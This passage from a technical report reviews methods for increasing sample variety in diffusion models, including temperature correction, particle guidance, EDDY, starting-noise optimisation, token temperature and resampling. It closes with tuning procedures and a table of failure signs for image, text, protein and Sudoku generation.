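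On Stable Diffusion XL, with five images per prompt, this method raised the Vendi score from 4.50 to 4.73 and lowered the CLIP score from 32.0 to 31.4. CADS reached 4.63 and 31.8, so neither method was better on both measures. When the model had to fill in a missing part of an image, the selective method scored slightly higher than CADS on both, with a Vendi score of 1.19 against 1.17 and a CLIP score of 32.11 against 32.04.

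### Why raising the temperature needs a correction

Another approach changes the target distribution by raising the data density p(x) to a power q below 1 and rescaling it to integrate to 1. This makes rare modes relatively more common. The temperature is 1/q. If three equally narrow clusters hold 80%, 10% and 10% of the data, q = 0.5 makes each cluster's share proportional to the square root of its original share, giving 59%, 21% and 21%.

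The gradient of q log p is q times the gradient of log p, so multiplying the score by q at every step looks like an easy way to sample from this target. At noise level σ, however, a narrow mode with share π and centre μ contributes roughly π N(x; μ, σ²) to the noisy density. Raising that to the power q gives a term proportional to

π^q exp(−q(x − μ)²/(2σ²))

The factor π^q changes the shares as intended. But the exponential now describes a Gaussian with variance σ²/q, which is wider than the sampler's noise schedule specifies for that step. The pull towards each mode is therefore too weak, and the sampler doesn't remove all the noise.

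The error can be large. For a single Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5 and q = 0.9, the correct target has a standard deviation of 0.5/√0.9 = 0.53. Multiplying the score by 0.9 and running the deterministic sampler from noise level 80 gives a standard deviation of 0.5 × 160^0.1 = 0.83 instead.

Li, Aksan and colleagues correct this by running the network as if the noise level were √q σ. At that level each mode has variance qσ², and raising it to the power q brings the variance back to σ². In terms of the clean prediction, the corrected score is

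q × (D(x; √q σ) − x)/(qσ²) = (D(x; √q σ) − x)/σ²

The two factors of q cancel, so the sampler only has to replace D(x; σ) with D(x; √q σ). This gives the denoiser a lower noise level than the state actually has. The change requires no extra computation, and in the single-Gaussian example it gives the correct standard deviation of 0.53.

Li, Aksan and colleagues tested the correction on two-dimensional data with three clusters. They trained a small network, drew 10,000 samples at each setting, and assigned each sample to its nearest cluster.

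| Power q | Target shares | Observed shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38%, 31%, 31% | 46%, 23%, 31% |
| 0.5 | 59%, 21%, 21% | 64%, 17%, 19% |
| 1 | 80%, 10%, 10% | 79%, 9%, 12% |
| 5 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 99.9%, 0.1%, 0.1% |

The common cluster still gets too many samples when q is below 1. The derivation assumes that the modes are far apart relative to the noise, but samples settle into a mode while the modes still overlap. At very high noise, the clean prediction is close to the mean of the original data regardless of the noise level given to the network, so the early steps still pull samples toward the common cluster.

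### Temperature on image models

Li, Aksan and colleagues raised the temperature in image models only during the first third of the steps. Fidelity below is the VQA score, except for DiT, where it is classifier accuracy because DiT takes class labels instead of prompts.

| Model | Power q | Vendi: ordinary | Vendi: CADS | Vendi: temperature | Fidelity: ordinary | Fidelity: CADS | Fidelity: temperature |
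|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | 0.20 | 13.45 | 15.03 | 13.86 | 0.879 | 0.745 | 0.859 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.88 | 14.13 | 14.80 | 14.27 | 0.819 | 0.820 | 0.824 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.94 | 12.70 | 13.89 | 13.12 | 0.903 | 0.810 | 0.904 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.78 | 12.21 | 8.29 | 12.43 | 0.924 | 0.398 | 0.897 |

Temperature raised the Vendi score, a measure of variety, by only 1% to 3%. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, fidelity did not fall, which suggests a slightly better trade-off between fidelity and variety. On the other two models, fidelity fell somewhat, and a slightly lower guidance weight might have given the same result. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, CADS clearly increased variety more than temperature did at the same fidelity.

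The comparison also included Feynman–Kac correctors, which run a large batch of samples together and repeatedly favour those that fit the higher-temperature target. This corrects the distribution exactly in theory, but in these tests it lowered the Vendi score on two of the three models it could run on and added visible noise to the images.

The best value of q varied from 0.20 to 0.94, so q needs to be tuned for each model. If q is too low, noise artefacts dominate, and fidelity and the Vendi score both fall. As q rises towards 1, fidelity climbs fairly steadily, while the Vendi score peaks and then returns to its ordinary level.

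Li, Aksan and colleagues also raised the temperature in one third of the steps at a time:

- In the first third, the images differed in overall composition.
- In the middle third, the composition stayed the same and medium-sized structures changed.
- In the last third, only surface detail changed.

This fits the earlier account, in which sampling settles broad structure first. The evidence for the three kinds of variation is mostly example images, but in scores from a wider sweep, the early third of steps usually gave the largest gain in variety, except with Stable Diffusion XL. The most useful steps are therefore those where the assumption of well-separated modes is least accurate, which may be one reason the gains are modest.

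### Making samples repel each other

The methods above leave the samples in a batch independent of one another. Particle guidance links them. At each step, Corso, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Particle Guidance*, measure the similarity of every pair of samples and push similar ones apart. A common choice of similarity is k(x_i, x_j) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/h), where h sets how far the repulsion reaches. The clean prediction for sample i then becomes

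D_i + (2ασ²/h) Σ_j k(x_i, x_j)(x_i − x_j)

where α sets the strength. Samples that are already far apart hardly affect each other. Computing the similarities takes little time compared with running the denoiser, but the whole batch has to go through the steps together.

Corso and colleagues generated four images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5, with and without repulsion between the images, and varied the guidance weight from 6 to 10. At the same CLIP or aesthetic score, the batches generated with repulsion were usually more varied. This is direct evidence that repulsion improves the trade-off between quality and variety, because the comparison accounts for the variety gained by lowering the guidance weight. Repulsion worked better when it compared images by a vision network's features than by downsampled pixels.

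They also applied the method to the three-dimensional shapes that a drug-like molecule can take. The share of known shapes that the samples covered rose from 72.7% to 77.0%, and the share of samples close to a known shape rose from 55.2% to 68.9%. It is not obvious why repulsion alone would make individual samples more accurate.

Tests on newer image models are less favourable. Vinograd and colleagues point out that the repulsive force pushes every sample away from the data distribution, whether or not the batch needs spreading out. Their method, EDDY, replaces this force with a motion that in theory leaves each sample's own distribution p unchanged, much as stirring a liquid moves each drop without making the liquid denser anywhere. The motion comes from a matrix A with A_ij = −A_ji. The motion's effect on the density is the sum of ∂²(pA_ij)/∂x_i∂x_j over all i and j, which is zero because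 each term cancels the one with i and j swapped.

Vinograd and colleagues then prove that a motion with this property keeps independent samples independent, so it adds no variety if the samples start out that way. EDDY therefore starts from linked noise. It subtracts the batch average from each of the n starting states and multiplies the result by √(n/(n − 1)). Each starting state still has the usual Gaussian distribution, but the states now tend to lie on opposite sides of zero, and with two samples one is the mirror image of the other. Once the samples are linked, the motion can add variety, but it can also shift each sample's distribution.

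The linked noise on its own hardly changed how similar the images were. Much of EDDY's variety in practice comes from the sampler's finite steps, which break the exact cancellation and make the samples depend on each other. A more accurate solver may therefore remove some of the gain in variety.

Vinograd and colleagues tuned several methods on FLUX.1-dev to about the same variety. FID here measures the distance from the model's ordinary images.

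| Method | Similarity within a batch | FID | CLIP score | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 0.707 | 20.5 | 25.6 | 6.43 |
| CADS | 0.575 | 27.9 | 22.5 | 6.61 |
| Particle guidance | 0.568 | 46.1 | 24.4 | 5.72 |
| EDDY | 0.564 | 30.8 | 25.2 | 5.97 |

EDDY was better than particle guidance on every measure of quality. CADS produced the best-looking images but followed the prompts least closely. It ran at a guidance weight of 5, and the others at 3.5, which may have helped its image quality. The table ranks the methods but doesn't compare them with simply lowering the guidance weight, so it can't show whether any of them improves the trade-off between validity and variety.

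A smaller experiment used five equally common clusters in two dimensions and batches of five samples. Five independent samples cover 5 × (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 3.36 clusters on average. EDDY covered more, and statistical tests detected no change in the distribution of a single sample. Particle guidance also passed these tests, so they were not sensitive enough to detect the distortion that EDDY is meant to avoid.

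EDDY acts only during the first fifth of the steps, but on one graphics processor it raised the time for a batch of four Stable Diffusion XL images from 8 to 14 seconds. Particle guidance took 9 seconds. On FLUX.1-dev, independent samples took 25.0 seconds, particle guidance took 25.9 and EDDY took 28.7.

### What a linked batch can and cannot do

Linking samples without changing the distribution of any one of them can increase variety only to a limited extent. Suppose a mode has probability p. At least one of N independent samples lands in it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Linking the samples can raise this probability to at most Np, and it reaches Np only if no two samples ever land in the mode together.

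| Share of the mode | Four independent samples | Four linked samples, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 68% | 100% |
| 10% | 34% | 40% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 4% |

Linking the samples in a batch can therefore spread them over the common modes, but it hardly helps with rare ones. Making rare modes much more likely requires changing the distribution of each sample, for example by raising the temperature.

Repulsion with a hand-designed similarity measure also changes that distribution, and the change is hard to calculate. Corso and colleagues derive a formula for the joint distribution of a batch, but it depends on the unknown data distribution. The change matters little to someone choosing a picture, but a chemist estimating how often a molecule takes each shape needs to know the probability of each sample to correct for it. Corso and colleagues also describe how to train the repulsion so that each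 sample keeps its original distribution, which requires additional training.

Linked samples also invalidate the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) and the formula for the expected number of distinct valid answers, both described earlier, because they assume independence. Treating each batch as one observation and repeating the experiment with many batches solves this problem. Vinograd and colleagues needed independent images to calculate FID, so they took only one from each batch.

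### Choosing the starting noise

With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise alone decides which image comes out for a given prompt. *Initialization is Half the Battle* improves the start and then samples as usual. For each starting state x, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the method calculates

U(x) = ‖D(x, c) − D(x, ∅)‖

where c is the prompt and ∅ is an empty prompt. A large U means that the prompt pulls strongly on this start. Over 1,000 prompts, batches with a higher average U tended to be less varied, with a rank correlation of −0.4. The method, called DivIn, then updates the start:

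x′ = x − η(τ∇U(x) + x) + √(2η) ξ

Here η is the step size, τ sets the strength, and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. The first term in the bracket moves the starting noise to where the prompt has a weaker effect. The second term draws it back towards zero and the fresh noise spreads it out again, so together they keep it similar to ordinary starting noise. In the image model tested, ordinary starting noise almost always has a length near 128. An earlier method that minimised a related quantity without adding noise produced shorter starting noise, and strict settings led to visible artefacts.

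A single DivIn update raised recall on ImageNet classes from 0.503 to 0.569, while precision fell only from 0.833 to 0.825 and the time per image rose by about 3%. Trade-off curves over a range of settings moved outward when DivIn was added to CADS, particle guidance or interval guidance. The samples also remain independent, because DivIn changes each start without reference to the others.

The gains were smaller on Stable Diffusion 3.5. DivIn raised the Vendi score of four images from 1.80 to 1.86, compared with 1.88 for CADS and 1.96 for interval guidance. Interval guidance also kept the CLIP score within 0.4% of its ordinary value, and adding DivIn to it raised the Vendi score only to 1.97. Limiting when guidance acts can therefore add more variety than some methods designed to increase it.

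Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, go further and optimise the starting noise for the finished images. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Generate a batch of images, usually four, from ordinary noise.
2. Score each image for quality and the whole batch for variety.
3. Differentiate these scores back through the sampler and adjust each starting state to improve them, with a penalty on unusual lengths.
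4. Repeat until the batch is varied enough or the compute budget runs out.

Every round generates the images again and differentiates through the whole run, which takes a lot of compute. Harrington and colleagues therefore used models that need very few steps. They compared their method with a search that starts with 64 candidates and keeps four. DreamSim is a learned measure of how different two images look, and HPSv2 is a learned preference score.

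| Method | SDXL-Turbo: DreamSim | SDXL-Turbo: HPSv2 | FLUX.1 schnell: DreamSim | FLUX.1 schnell: HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 0.262 | 0.284 | 0.307 | 0.304 |
| Search among 64 | 0.336 | 0.273 | 0.413 | 0.296 |
| Optimised noise | 0.457 | 0.292 | 0.446 | 0.293 |

On SDXL-Turbo, optimisation improved both variety and preference. The preference gain is weaker evidence because the optimisation used HPSv2 as its quality score. The Vendi score rose from 2.00 to its maximum of 4.00, but this is also weaker evidence because the optimisation increased a closely related measure. The 74% rise in DreamSim is more convincing because this optimisation did not use DreamSim. On FLUX.1 schnell, variety rose while preference fell.

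Harrington and colleagues also found a change that needs no optimisation. Ordinary starting noise has equal power at every spatial frequency. They strengthened the low frequencies slightly to make pink noise, then rescaled it to the usual variance. On SDXL-Turbo, DreamSim rose from 0.262 to 0.296 with no loss of preference. On FLUX.1 schnell, it rose from 0.307 to 0.362, but preference fell from 0.304 to 0.297. Low frequencies carry the broad layout of an image, so varying them more should vary the composition more.

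### Token temperature in masked text models

Masked diffusion models for text start every run from the same row of masks rather than from random noise. The network predicts a probability for each possible token at each masked position. The sampler fills in some positions, runs the network again, and repeats until no masks are left. Any variety has to come from how the sampler draws tokens and the order in which it fills positions.

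At token temperature τ, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, so τ above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely. It does this one position at a time, which is not the same as applying the temperature to the probabilities of whole texts.

Arithmetic sequences show the difficulty. Suppose a model has to write six equally spaced numbers, with the first one given. The second number sets the spacing, and any of ten choices is valid, but the model gives one of them 90% of the probability and splits the rest evenly. Each of the last four numbers then has only one correct value. The model gives it 99% and spreads the remaining 1% over 99 wrong tokens. For ten sequences written from left to right, exact calculation gives:

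| Temperature | Valid | Unique among ten | Distinct valid sequences among ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere | 96% | 23% | 1.9 |
| 1.5 everywhere | 46% | 78% | 2.4 |
| 1.5 for the second number only | 96% | 41% | 3.7 |

Raising the temperature everywhere more than triples uniqueness, but most of the new sequences are wrong. The chance of an error at each of the last four positions rises from 1% to 18%, because many wrong tokens each gain some probability. Raising the temperature only at positions where more than one token is valid produces more distinct valid sequences without reducing validity.

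In this example, the sampler could also discard every token with a probability below 0.1% before raising the temperature. That would remove the wrong numbers and keep all ten spacings. In real text, no probability threshold separates errors from unusual but valid choices this cleanly.

### Which position to fill first

Filling several positions at once causes another kind of error because the sampler draws each token without knowing the others. If it draws the second and third numbers together, and each has a 90% chance of following the same spacing, both follow it only 81% of the time. At a temperature of 1.5, that falls to 47%. Higher temperatures therefore do more harm when the sampler fills more positions per step.

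Many samplers reduce these errors by first filling the positions where the model's predictions are most certain. Once two numbers of a sequence are in place, the others are nearly certain, so the sampler can fill them together with little risk. It fills uncertain positions later, when there is more context.

This order can reduce variety. In a common version, the sampler draws a candidate for every masked position, keeps those with the highest probabilities, and masks the rest again. Suppose a position has two valid tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If the sampler always keeps the first token, but masks the position again when it draws the second and then accepts whichever token it draws next, the first token's final share is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 84%. The order of filling therefore has an effect similar to lowering the temperature.

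### Entropy-based guidance and repeated attempts

Zhang and colleagues adjust the token probabilities according to what the rest of the text contains. They first ask how any such adjustment affects entropy. If a sampler adds γψ(y) to the log-probability of each token y, then for small γ the entropy changes at the rate

−Cov(log p(y), ψ(y))

Entropy falls when the adjustment favours tokens that are already likely, and rises when it favours unlikely ones. Lowering the temperature always favours likely tokens and raising it always favours unlikely ones, whichever would suit the text. The SAKE method can favour either.

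SAKE compares the network's internal vectors h_i and h_j for every pair of positions in the text. It gives each pair a weight w_ij, which is large when the vectors are similar and the positions are close together. With e_y as the embedding of token y and ℓ as the distance over which vectors count as similar, the adjustment at position i is

ψ_i(y) = (2/ℓ²) e_y · Σ_j w_ij² (h_i − h_j)

The adjustment favours tokens whose meaning differs from what nearby positions already express. It is strong when the text is repetitive and weak when the text is already varied, in which case the choice of token depends mostly on the model's own probabilities. The vectors representing these meanings come from a network pass that the sampler already has to run.

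SAKE compares positions within one text, so unlike particle guidance, it does not link separate samples. It can still make samples differ if it stops them from following the same repetitive reasoning.

The gain in pass@32 reported earlier came from using SAKE with LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter masked model, on the HumanEval benchmark. On MBPP, a second set of programming problems, pass@32 rose from 48.2% to 56.1%. However, pass@32 can rise even when each attempt is less likely to succeed. Zhang and colleagues also tested school mathematics problems, taking the most common answer from several attempts, and accuracy rose from 71.5% to 75.1%. Occasional lucky answers cannot produce that gain, because the correct answer has to be more common than any wrong one.

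## Choosing settings together and diagnosing failures

Most of the experiments so far varied one control at a time, but a sampler uses several at once, and they interact. Chen and colleagues point out that changing the guidance weight at one noise level also affects the rest of the run, because every later step starts from a different state.

Two settings that are acceptable alone can also leave too little variety when combined, because their effects can multiply. In the earlier Gaussian example, a guidance weight of 3 with the reverse process leaves samples with 62% of the conditional data's standard deviation, and a noise scale of 0.35 alone leaves 59%. The variance in this model is proportional to the noise scale at any guidance weight, so using both leaves 0.62 × 0.59 ≈ 37%.

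### A tuning procedure

1. State the requirement as a check that an output passes or fails. Fix the number of outputs to draw, and the network evaluations and checks to spend on them.
2. Measure the plain sampler, with as few extra controls as the model tolerates. Record validity and the number of distinct valid outputs, then double the steps and measure again.
3. Find the noise levels at which runs commit to a mode, by restarting them from intermediate states.
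4. Switch on each control in an early, a middle and a late window, keeping everything else fixed.
5. Vary the strength inside the best window and plot the trade-off curve.
6. Combine the controls that helped, starting from weaker settings, and compare each combination with the best single control at equal cost.
7. Test the winner and the plain sampler on prompts, puzzles or targets that played no part in the tuning.

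Doubling the steps matters because errors from coarse sampling can be mistaken for a fault in the network. In *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, Khilar (2026) found that a 256-step stochastic sampler for CIFAR-10 models produced some classes too often and others too rarely. Sampling the same network more carefully roughly halved the imbalance.

### Finding where runs commit

To apply the copying test described earlier, Khilar generated 320 images with a stochastic sampler, paused each run at 12 noise levels from 7.9 down to 0.1, and restarted every paused state 12 times with fresh noise, for a total of 46,080 restarts. Khilar used a separate classifier to label each finished image. A run counted as decided at a noise level if at least 11 of the 12 restarts ended in the original run's class at that level and at every lower one. At a single level, a state with a 90% chance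 of reaching that class meets the 11-of-12 threshold 66% of the time, and a state with a 50% chance meets it 0.3% of the time.

In these runs, the choice between a vehicle and an animal was settled at about twice the noise level at which the specific animal was settled. The ratio ranged from 1.75 to 2.5, depending on the definition of "settled". A model therefore has no single commitment level, and the test should use labels for the property that matters to the user, such as composition.

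Tuning needs less precision than this. Restarting each of fifty runs eight times at each of six noise levels takes 2,400 restarts, and each one runs only the remaining steps.

Khilar also tried a method that needs less compute, which scores many noisy images with a classifier and finds the noise level at which the scores split into two groups. It ranked pairs of classes in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.88. But rescaling the scores changed that noise level by a median factor of 4.5, so this method cannot set the edges of a window.

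The copying test needs fresh noise, so it doesn't work with a deterministic sampler. One can instead add noise to a finished sample and run the sampler again from there, a procedure that *Critical windows* analyses. The result may not describe ordinary deterministic runs exactly, because a deterministic sampler links noise levels differently than adding noise does. In a toy problem with exact scores, Khilar compared the noise level at which classes split along the sampler's runs with the level at which they split in noisy data. The ratio was 1.00 for the stochastic sampler and 1.36 for the deterministic one.

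### Windows, strengths and combinations

The branching test finds the range where runs commit. The middle window covers that range, the early window lies above it, and the late window lies below it. If the test is impractical, dividing the steps into equal thirds is a reasonable start. Li, Aksan and colleagues did this in their temperature experiments, and the three windows affected visibly different features of the images.

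Testing three controls in three windows gives nine settings. With 500 independent outputs per setting and validity near 80%, each measurement has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. If all nine settings were equally good, the highest-scoring one would on average score about 2.7 points above its true validity. Only a test on fresh conditions removes this bias. Drozdova and colleagues divided their validation puzzles into five groups and chose the noise setting with the highest average validity across them. They then ran that setting once per trained network on untouched test puzzles.

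A combination of settings is worth keeping if it moves the trade-off curve outward. In their tests of ConvergeFlow, Li and colleagues first combined guidance on the draft with repeated refinement, using 64 evaluations in total. More refinement generally lowered perplexity at a similar entropy. Adding unconditional guidance then mostly moved the results along the same curve. Since the first two controls could already reach the same balance, leaving out unconditional guidance saves tuning effort and makes the results little worse.

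### Steering or filtering

Filtering draws samples as usual and discards those that fail a check, while steering uses the requirement during sampling so that fewer fail. Filtering works with any checker, keeps the samples independent, and returns valid outputs in the same proportions as the model produces them. But if only a fraction p of samples pass, and drawing and checking one sample takes compute C, each valid output takes C/p on average.

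Filtering requires many more samples when valid outputs are rare. Cheng and colleagues list results for tasks in which a model has to build a protein around a given fragment. For the fragment 4JHW, none of five models had any successes in 1,000 designs, so filtering would have left no designs.

*MacroGuide* shows how large the gain from steering can be. Without a protein pocket, 5.3% of the unguided model's successful molecules were macrocycles, and 66.3% of those passed every physical check. Counting failed molecules too, about 3.3% of draws met every requirement. With guidance, 79% of draws did. Steering therefore takes less compute per valid macrocycle as long as a guided draw takes less than 24 times the compute of an unguided one. Diversity among the macrocycles also rose, from 0.707 to 0.771. Only 0.14% of the training molecules were macrocycles, so the unguided model may have learned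 few ways to make them.

When the number of checks is limited, the best method depends on that limit. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (Kalisz, Simons and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for improving structure predictions for calmodulin, a small protein. Each check measured a sample's similarity to the known structure on a scale from 0 to 1. Filtering kept the best tenth of the samples, and their average similarity was about 0.60 however many checks were allowed. Feynman–Kac steering, which the next subsection explains, scored 0.55 with 20 checks, but it scored higher than filtering with 200 or more and reached 0.73 with 1,000.

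The flat result for filtering follows largely from the design, because the average quality of the best tenth barely depends on how many samples there are. If Kalisz and colleagues had always kept the best two samples, filtering would have improved with the budget as well. A third method, which searched for better starting noise by mixing the noises that produced the best early samples, reached about 0.81. Across this protein and a second one with a different check, no method was best at every budget. The comparison measured only quality, so it doesn't show how varied the returned structures were.

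### When the less accurate sampler wins

A cheap and reliable check can make a less accurate sampler the better choice. In the GPFlow sweep of noise scales, diversity is the number of clusters per designable backbone, so multiplying it by designability gives distinct designable clusters per draw:

Noise scale 0.3: 0.977 × 0.27 ≈ 0.26

Noise scale 0.5: 0.826 × 0.45 ≈ 0.37

That is about 26 clusters per 100 samples at the lower noise scale and 37 at the higher one. Cheng and colleagues measured these ratios on about 512 samples, so the actual counts were about 135 and 190. The ratio falls as the number of samples grows, because early draws are more likely than later ones to land in new clusters. A real batch of 100 would therefore probably contain more clusters than these ratios imply. With a single draw, the lower noise scale is better because more of its backbones are designable. The order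 reverses somewhere between one draw and 512, but the published figures don't show where.

The check also takes compute, since folding eight sequences for each of 512 backbones requires 4,096 predictions. Even so, finding each distinct designable cluster takes about 30 predictions at a noise scale of 0.3 and 22 at 0.5.

An unreliable check weakens the case for the less accurate sampler. Suppose a check passes every valid output but also 10% of the invalid ones. If 95% of a sampler's outputs are valid, about 0.5% of the accepted outputs are invalid. If only 60% are valid, about 6% of the accepted outputs are invalid, and a human or a laboratory has to catch them.

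### Resampling during the run

Some steering methods need only a score, with no gradient. They belong to a family called sequential Monte Carlo, which runs a population of samples together and repeatedly copies the promising ones. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced the version known as Feynman–Kac steering. A typical run goes as follows:

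1. Start a population of runs, for example 16, from different noise.
2. Advance every run by a few steps, adding fresh noise.
3. Score each run's clean prediction with a reward r.
4. Give each run the weight exp(λ(r_now − r_before)), which favours runs whose score has risen.
5. Draw 16 states from the population with replacement, in proportion to their weights. This copies some runs and removes others.
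6. Continue from the new states, and repeat until the samples are finished.

When the weights along one run are multiplied, the intermediate rewards cancel, leaving exp(λ × total rise in reward), where λ sets how much the reward counts. With enough runs, the finished samples should follow a distribution proportional to p(x)exp(λr(x)), as *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) describes. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of runs and reward evaluations, according to *Controllable protein design with particle-based Feynman-Kac steering* (2025).

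Resampling is hard to time. Early in a run, the clean prediction is an average of many possible outputs, so its score may be a poor guide to the finished sample. The score becomes more reliable later, but by then copies of one state have little chance to become different. Kalisz and colleagues resampled only in the first three-quarters of each run, because their model adds no noise in the last quarter, so copies made then would stay identical. *A General Framework* resamples only at intervals, which encourages exploration and saves computation. *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (2025) confines resampling to a range of times, and reports that this improves quality and preserves diversity.

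Resampling also reduces the number of distinct runs. Suppose four runs have weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and we draw four times with replacement in proportion to those weights. Each run survives with probability 1 − (1 − weight)⁴, so about two of the four survive on average. Later steps can make the copies differ, but they cannot recover anything that only the lost runs contained.

The usual warning measure, the effective sample size, doesn't detect this loss. It equals 1/Σw², where the weights w add up to 1. In the example it is 1.9, which is below half of the population, a common threshold for resampling. Resampling makes all weights equal and returns it to its maximum of 4, although half of the ancestors have probably gone. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Keep the Lineages Alive* that this kind of resampling loses about a third of the runs even when all weights are equal.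 With 16 runs, 10.3 survive on average.

In their tests on school mathematics problems, only 5.2 of 16 ancestors survived to the end with one masked text model and 1.1 with another. Their remedy keeps the weights unequal after resampling and limits the largest to about six times the smallest. Before resampling, it also raises very low weights to a sixteenth of the highest, so that a run with a poor early score can recover. With the first model, the remedy raised the number of surviving ancestors to 10.0.

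Ahmadi and colleagues tested the remedy in twelve combinations of model, reward and benchmark. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in the population rose in all twelve, by 1.8 to 25.6 percentage points. When a reward model was used to select one answer per problem, accuracy rose in eleven. The remedy requires no extra network evaluations.

*VASR* (2026) calls this loss of diversity the core bottleneck of methods that resample, but the size of the loss varies. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) found that higher rewards came with fewer distinct four-word sequences. In *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), the diversity score for two-word phrases was 0.71 with resampling and 0.74 when choosing the best of several independent samples. That loss may have been small because fresh noise was added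 after each copy. Counting phrases can also miss repetition when texts express the same idea in different words.

For antibody fragments, *Inference-Time Steering Across Scaffolds and Epitopes for Sample-Efficient De Novo Nanobody Design* (2026) found that steering narrowed the range of structures within each run of the method, while independent runs reached different ones. Several small populations may therefore cover more structures than one large population, although each has fewer candidates to choose from. Labelling each candidate at the start of a run and counting the labels left at the end takes almost no compute and shows the loss of variety directly.

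### Why the best timing differs between tasks

The experiments in this report give different advice about when to act.

| Task | Control | Timing that worked best | Where validity may be decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Guidance | Middle of the run | As the class and composition form |
| Text with continuous models | Guidance on the draft, repeated refinement | Towards the end | As each position settles on a word |
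| Sudoku and similar puzzles | Added noise | Strong early, then decaying to zero | When the digits first settle, since later steps rarely reverse them |
| Macrocycles | Ring penalty | From the start, or by halfway | As the overall shape forms |

The last column is an interpretation, which suggests that a control helps most while the feature that determines validity is still undecided. For images, guidance before that point narrows the range of compositions. For text, applying a control early may similarly narrow the range of topics before the sampler starts choosing individual words. A puzzle has one global rule, so a wrong digit anywhere makes the grid invalid, and strong early noise gives the sampler a chance to replace it.

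These experiments used different controls and measures, so they don't isolate the effect of the task. The labels also make images and text seem more different than they are. The best guidance interval on ImageNet ran from noise level 1.61 down to 0.19. Over the same range, the most end-weighted ConvergeFlow schedule rises from 38% to 84% of its full strength. Images and word vectors have different scales, so the noise levels don't correspond exactly, but neither schedule applies strong guidance at high noise.

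The advice for puzzles may depend on how the network was trained. *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning* (2026) tested a different kind of solver on Sudoku-Extreme, which solved 99.6% of the puzzles when the noise level decayed and 99.9% when it stayed fixed. Drawing fresh noise at every step mattered far more. With decaying noise levels, the solver solved 37.9% when it reused the same noise sample throughout, and 75.6% with no noise.

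Results on proteins give some support for settling broad structure early. GPFlow adds residues to a backbone during sampling, and adding them late lowered designability from 96.1% to 91.6% while diversity stayed at 0.26. Cheng and colleagues suggest that adding residues earlier leaves more steps for refining the positions.

A variant of the branching test that records whether each restart is valid, rather than its class, could check the interpretation on any task with a reliable checker. Validity is decided at the noise levels where the share of valid restarts from individual states moves towards 0% or 100%.

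### Failure signs and how to test them

| Sign | Likely causes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Near-identical layouts | Strong guidance at high noise, too little early noise, or lost ancestors after resampling | Remove guidance above the commitment range and rerun from the same starting noise. With resampling, count the surviving ancestors. |
| Different layouts with identical details | Strong late guidance, coarse final steps, or restarts near the end | Change the late settings only, and add steps at low noise. |
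| Plausible parts that break a rule as a whole | Early errors that the sampler preserves, or a network that has not learned the rule | Check the clean predictions during the run. Try restarts or early noise that decays. |
| Repetitive text | Feedback through self-conditioning, or strong guidance on the draft | Lower the guidance on the draft. Compare entropy with human text, and compare texts with each other. |
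| Oversaturated images | Strong guidance at high noise | Lower the weight only at high noise, and compare the colour statistics with those of real images. |
| Gains that vanish at equal cost | Extra evaluations or checks, or a comparison with a badly tuned sampler | Give the plain sampler the same budget and tune it equally well. |

A sampler can get a perfect validity score while producing the same output every time. Drozdova generated 25,000 Sudoku grids with a deterministic sampler after turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network. All the grids were valid but identical, regardless of the starting noise. DDPM with dropout produced 20,962 valid grids in 25,000 draws, all of them different.

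When an output has plausible parts but breaks a rule, the clean predictions help show whether the sampler or the network is the cause. If valid predictions appear during a run and then disappear, as in many of the failed Sudoku-Extreme runs, the network can produce a valid answer but the sampler doesn't keep it. Stopping at the first valid prediction may be enough. If no valid prediction appears, the network is a more likely cause, though a different sampler may still help by giving it better inputs.

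*Self-conditioned Flow Map Language Models via Fixed-point Flows* (2026) guards against repetitive text by counting a model as strong only if low perplexity comes with an entropy near 5.44, the value for the training text. This entropy measures only the variety within each text, so it is still necessary to compare texts with each other.

The explanation for oversaturated images is less certain because it rests mainly on the link Jin and colleagues draw between early guidance and strong colours. If lowering the guidance weight at high noise leaves the colours unchanged, the next settings to test are the late guidance weight and the number of steps.
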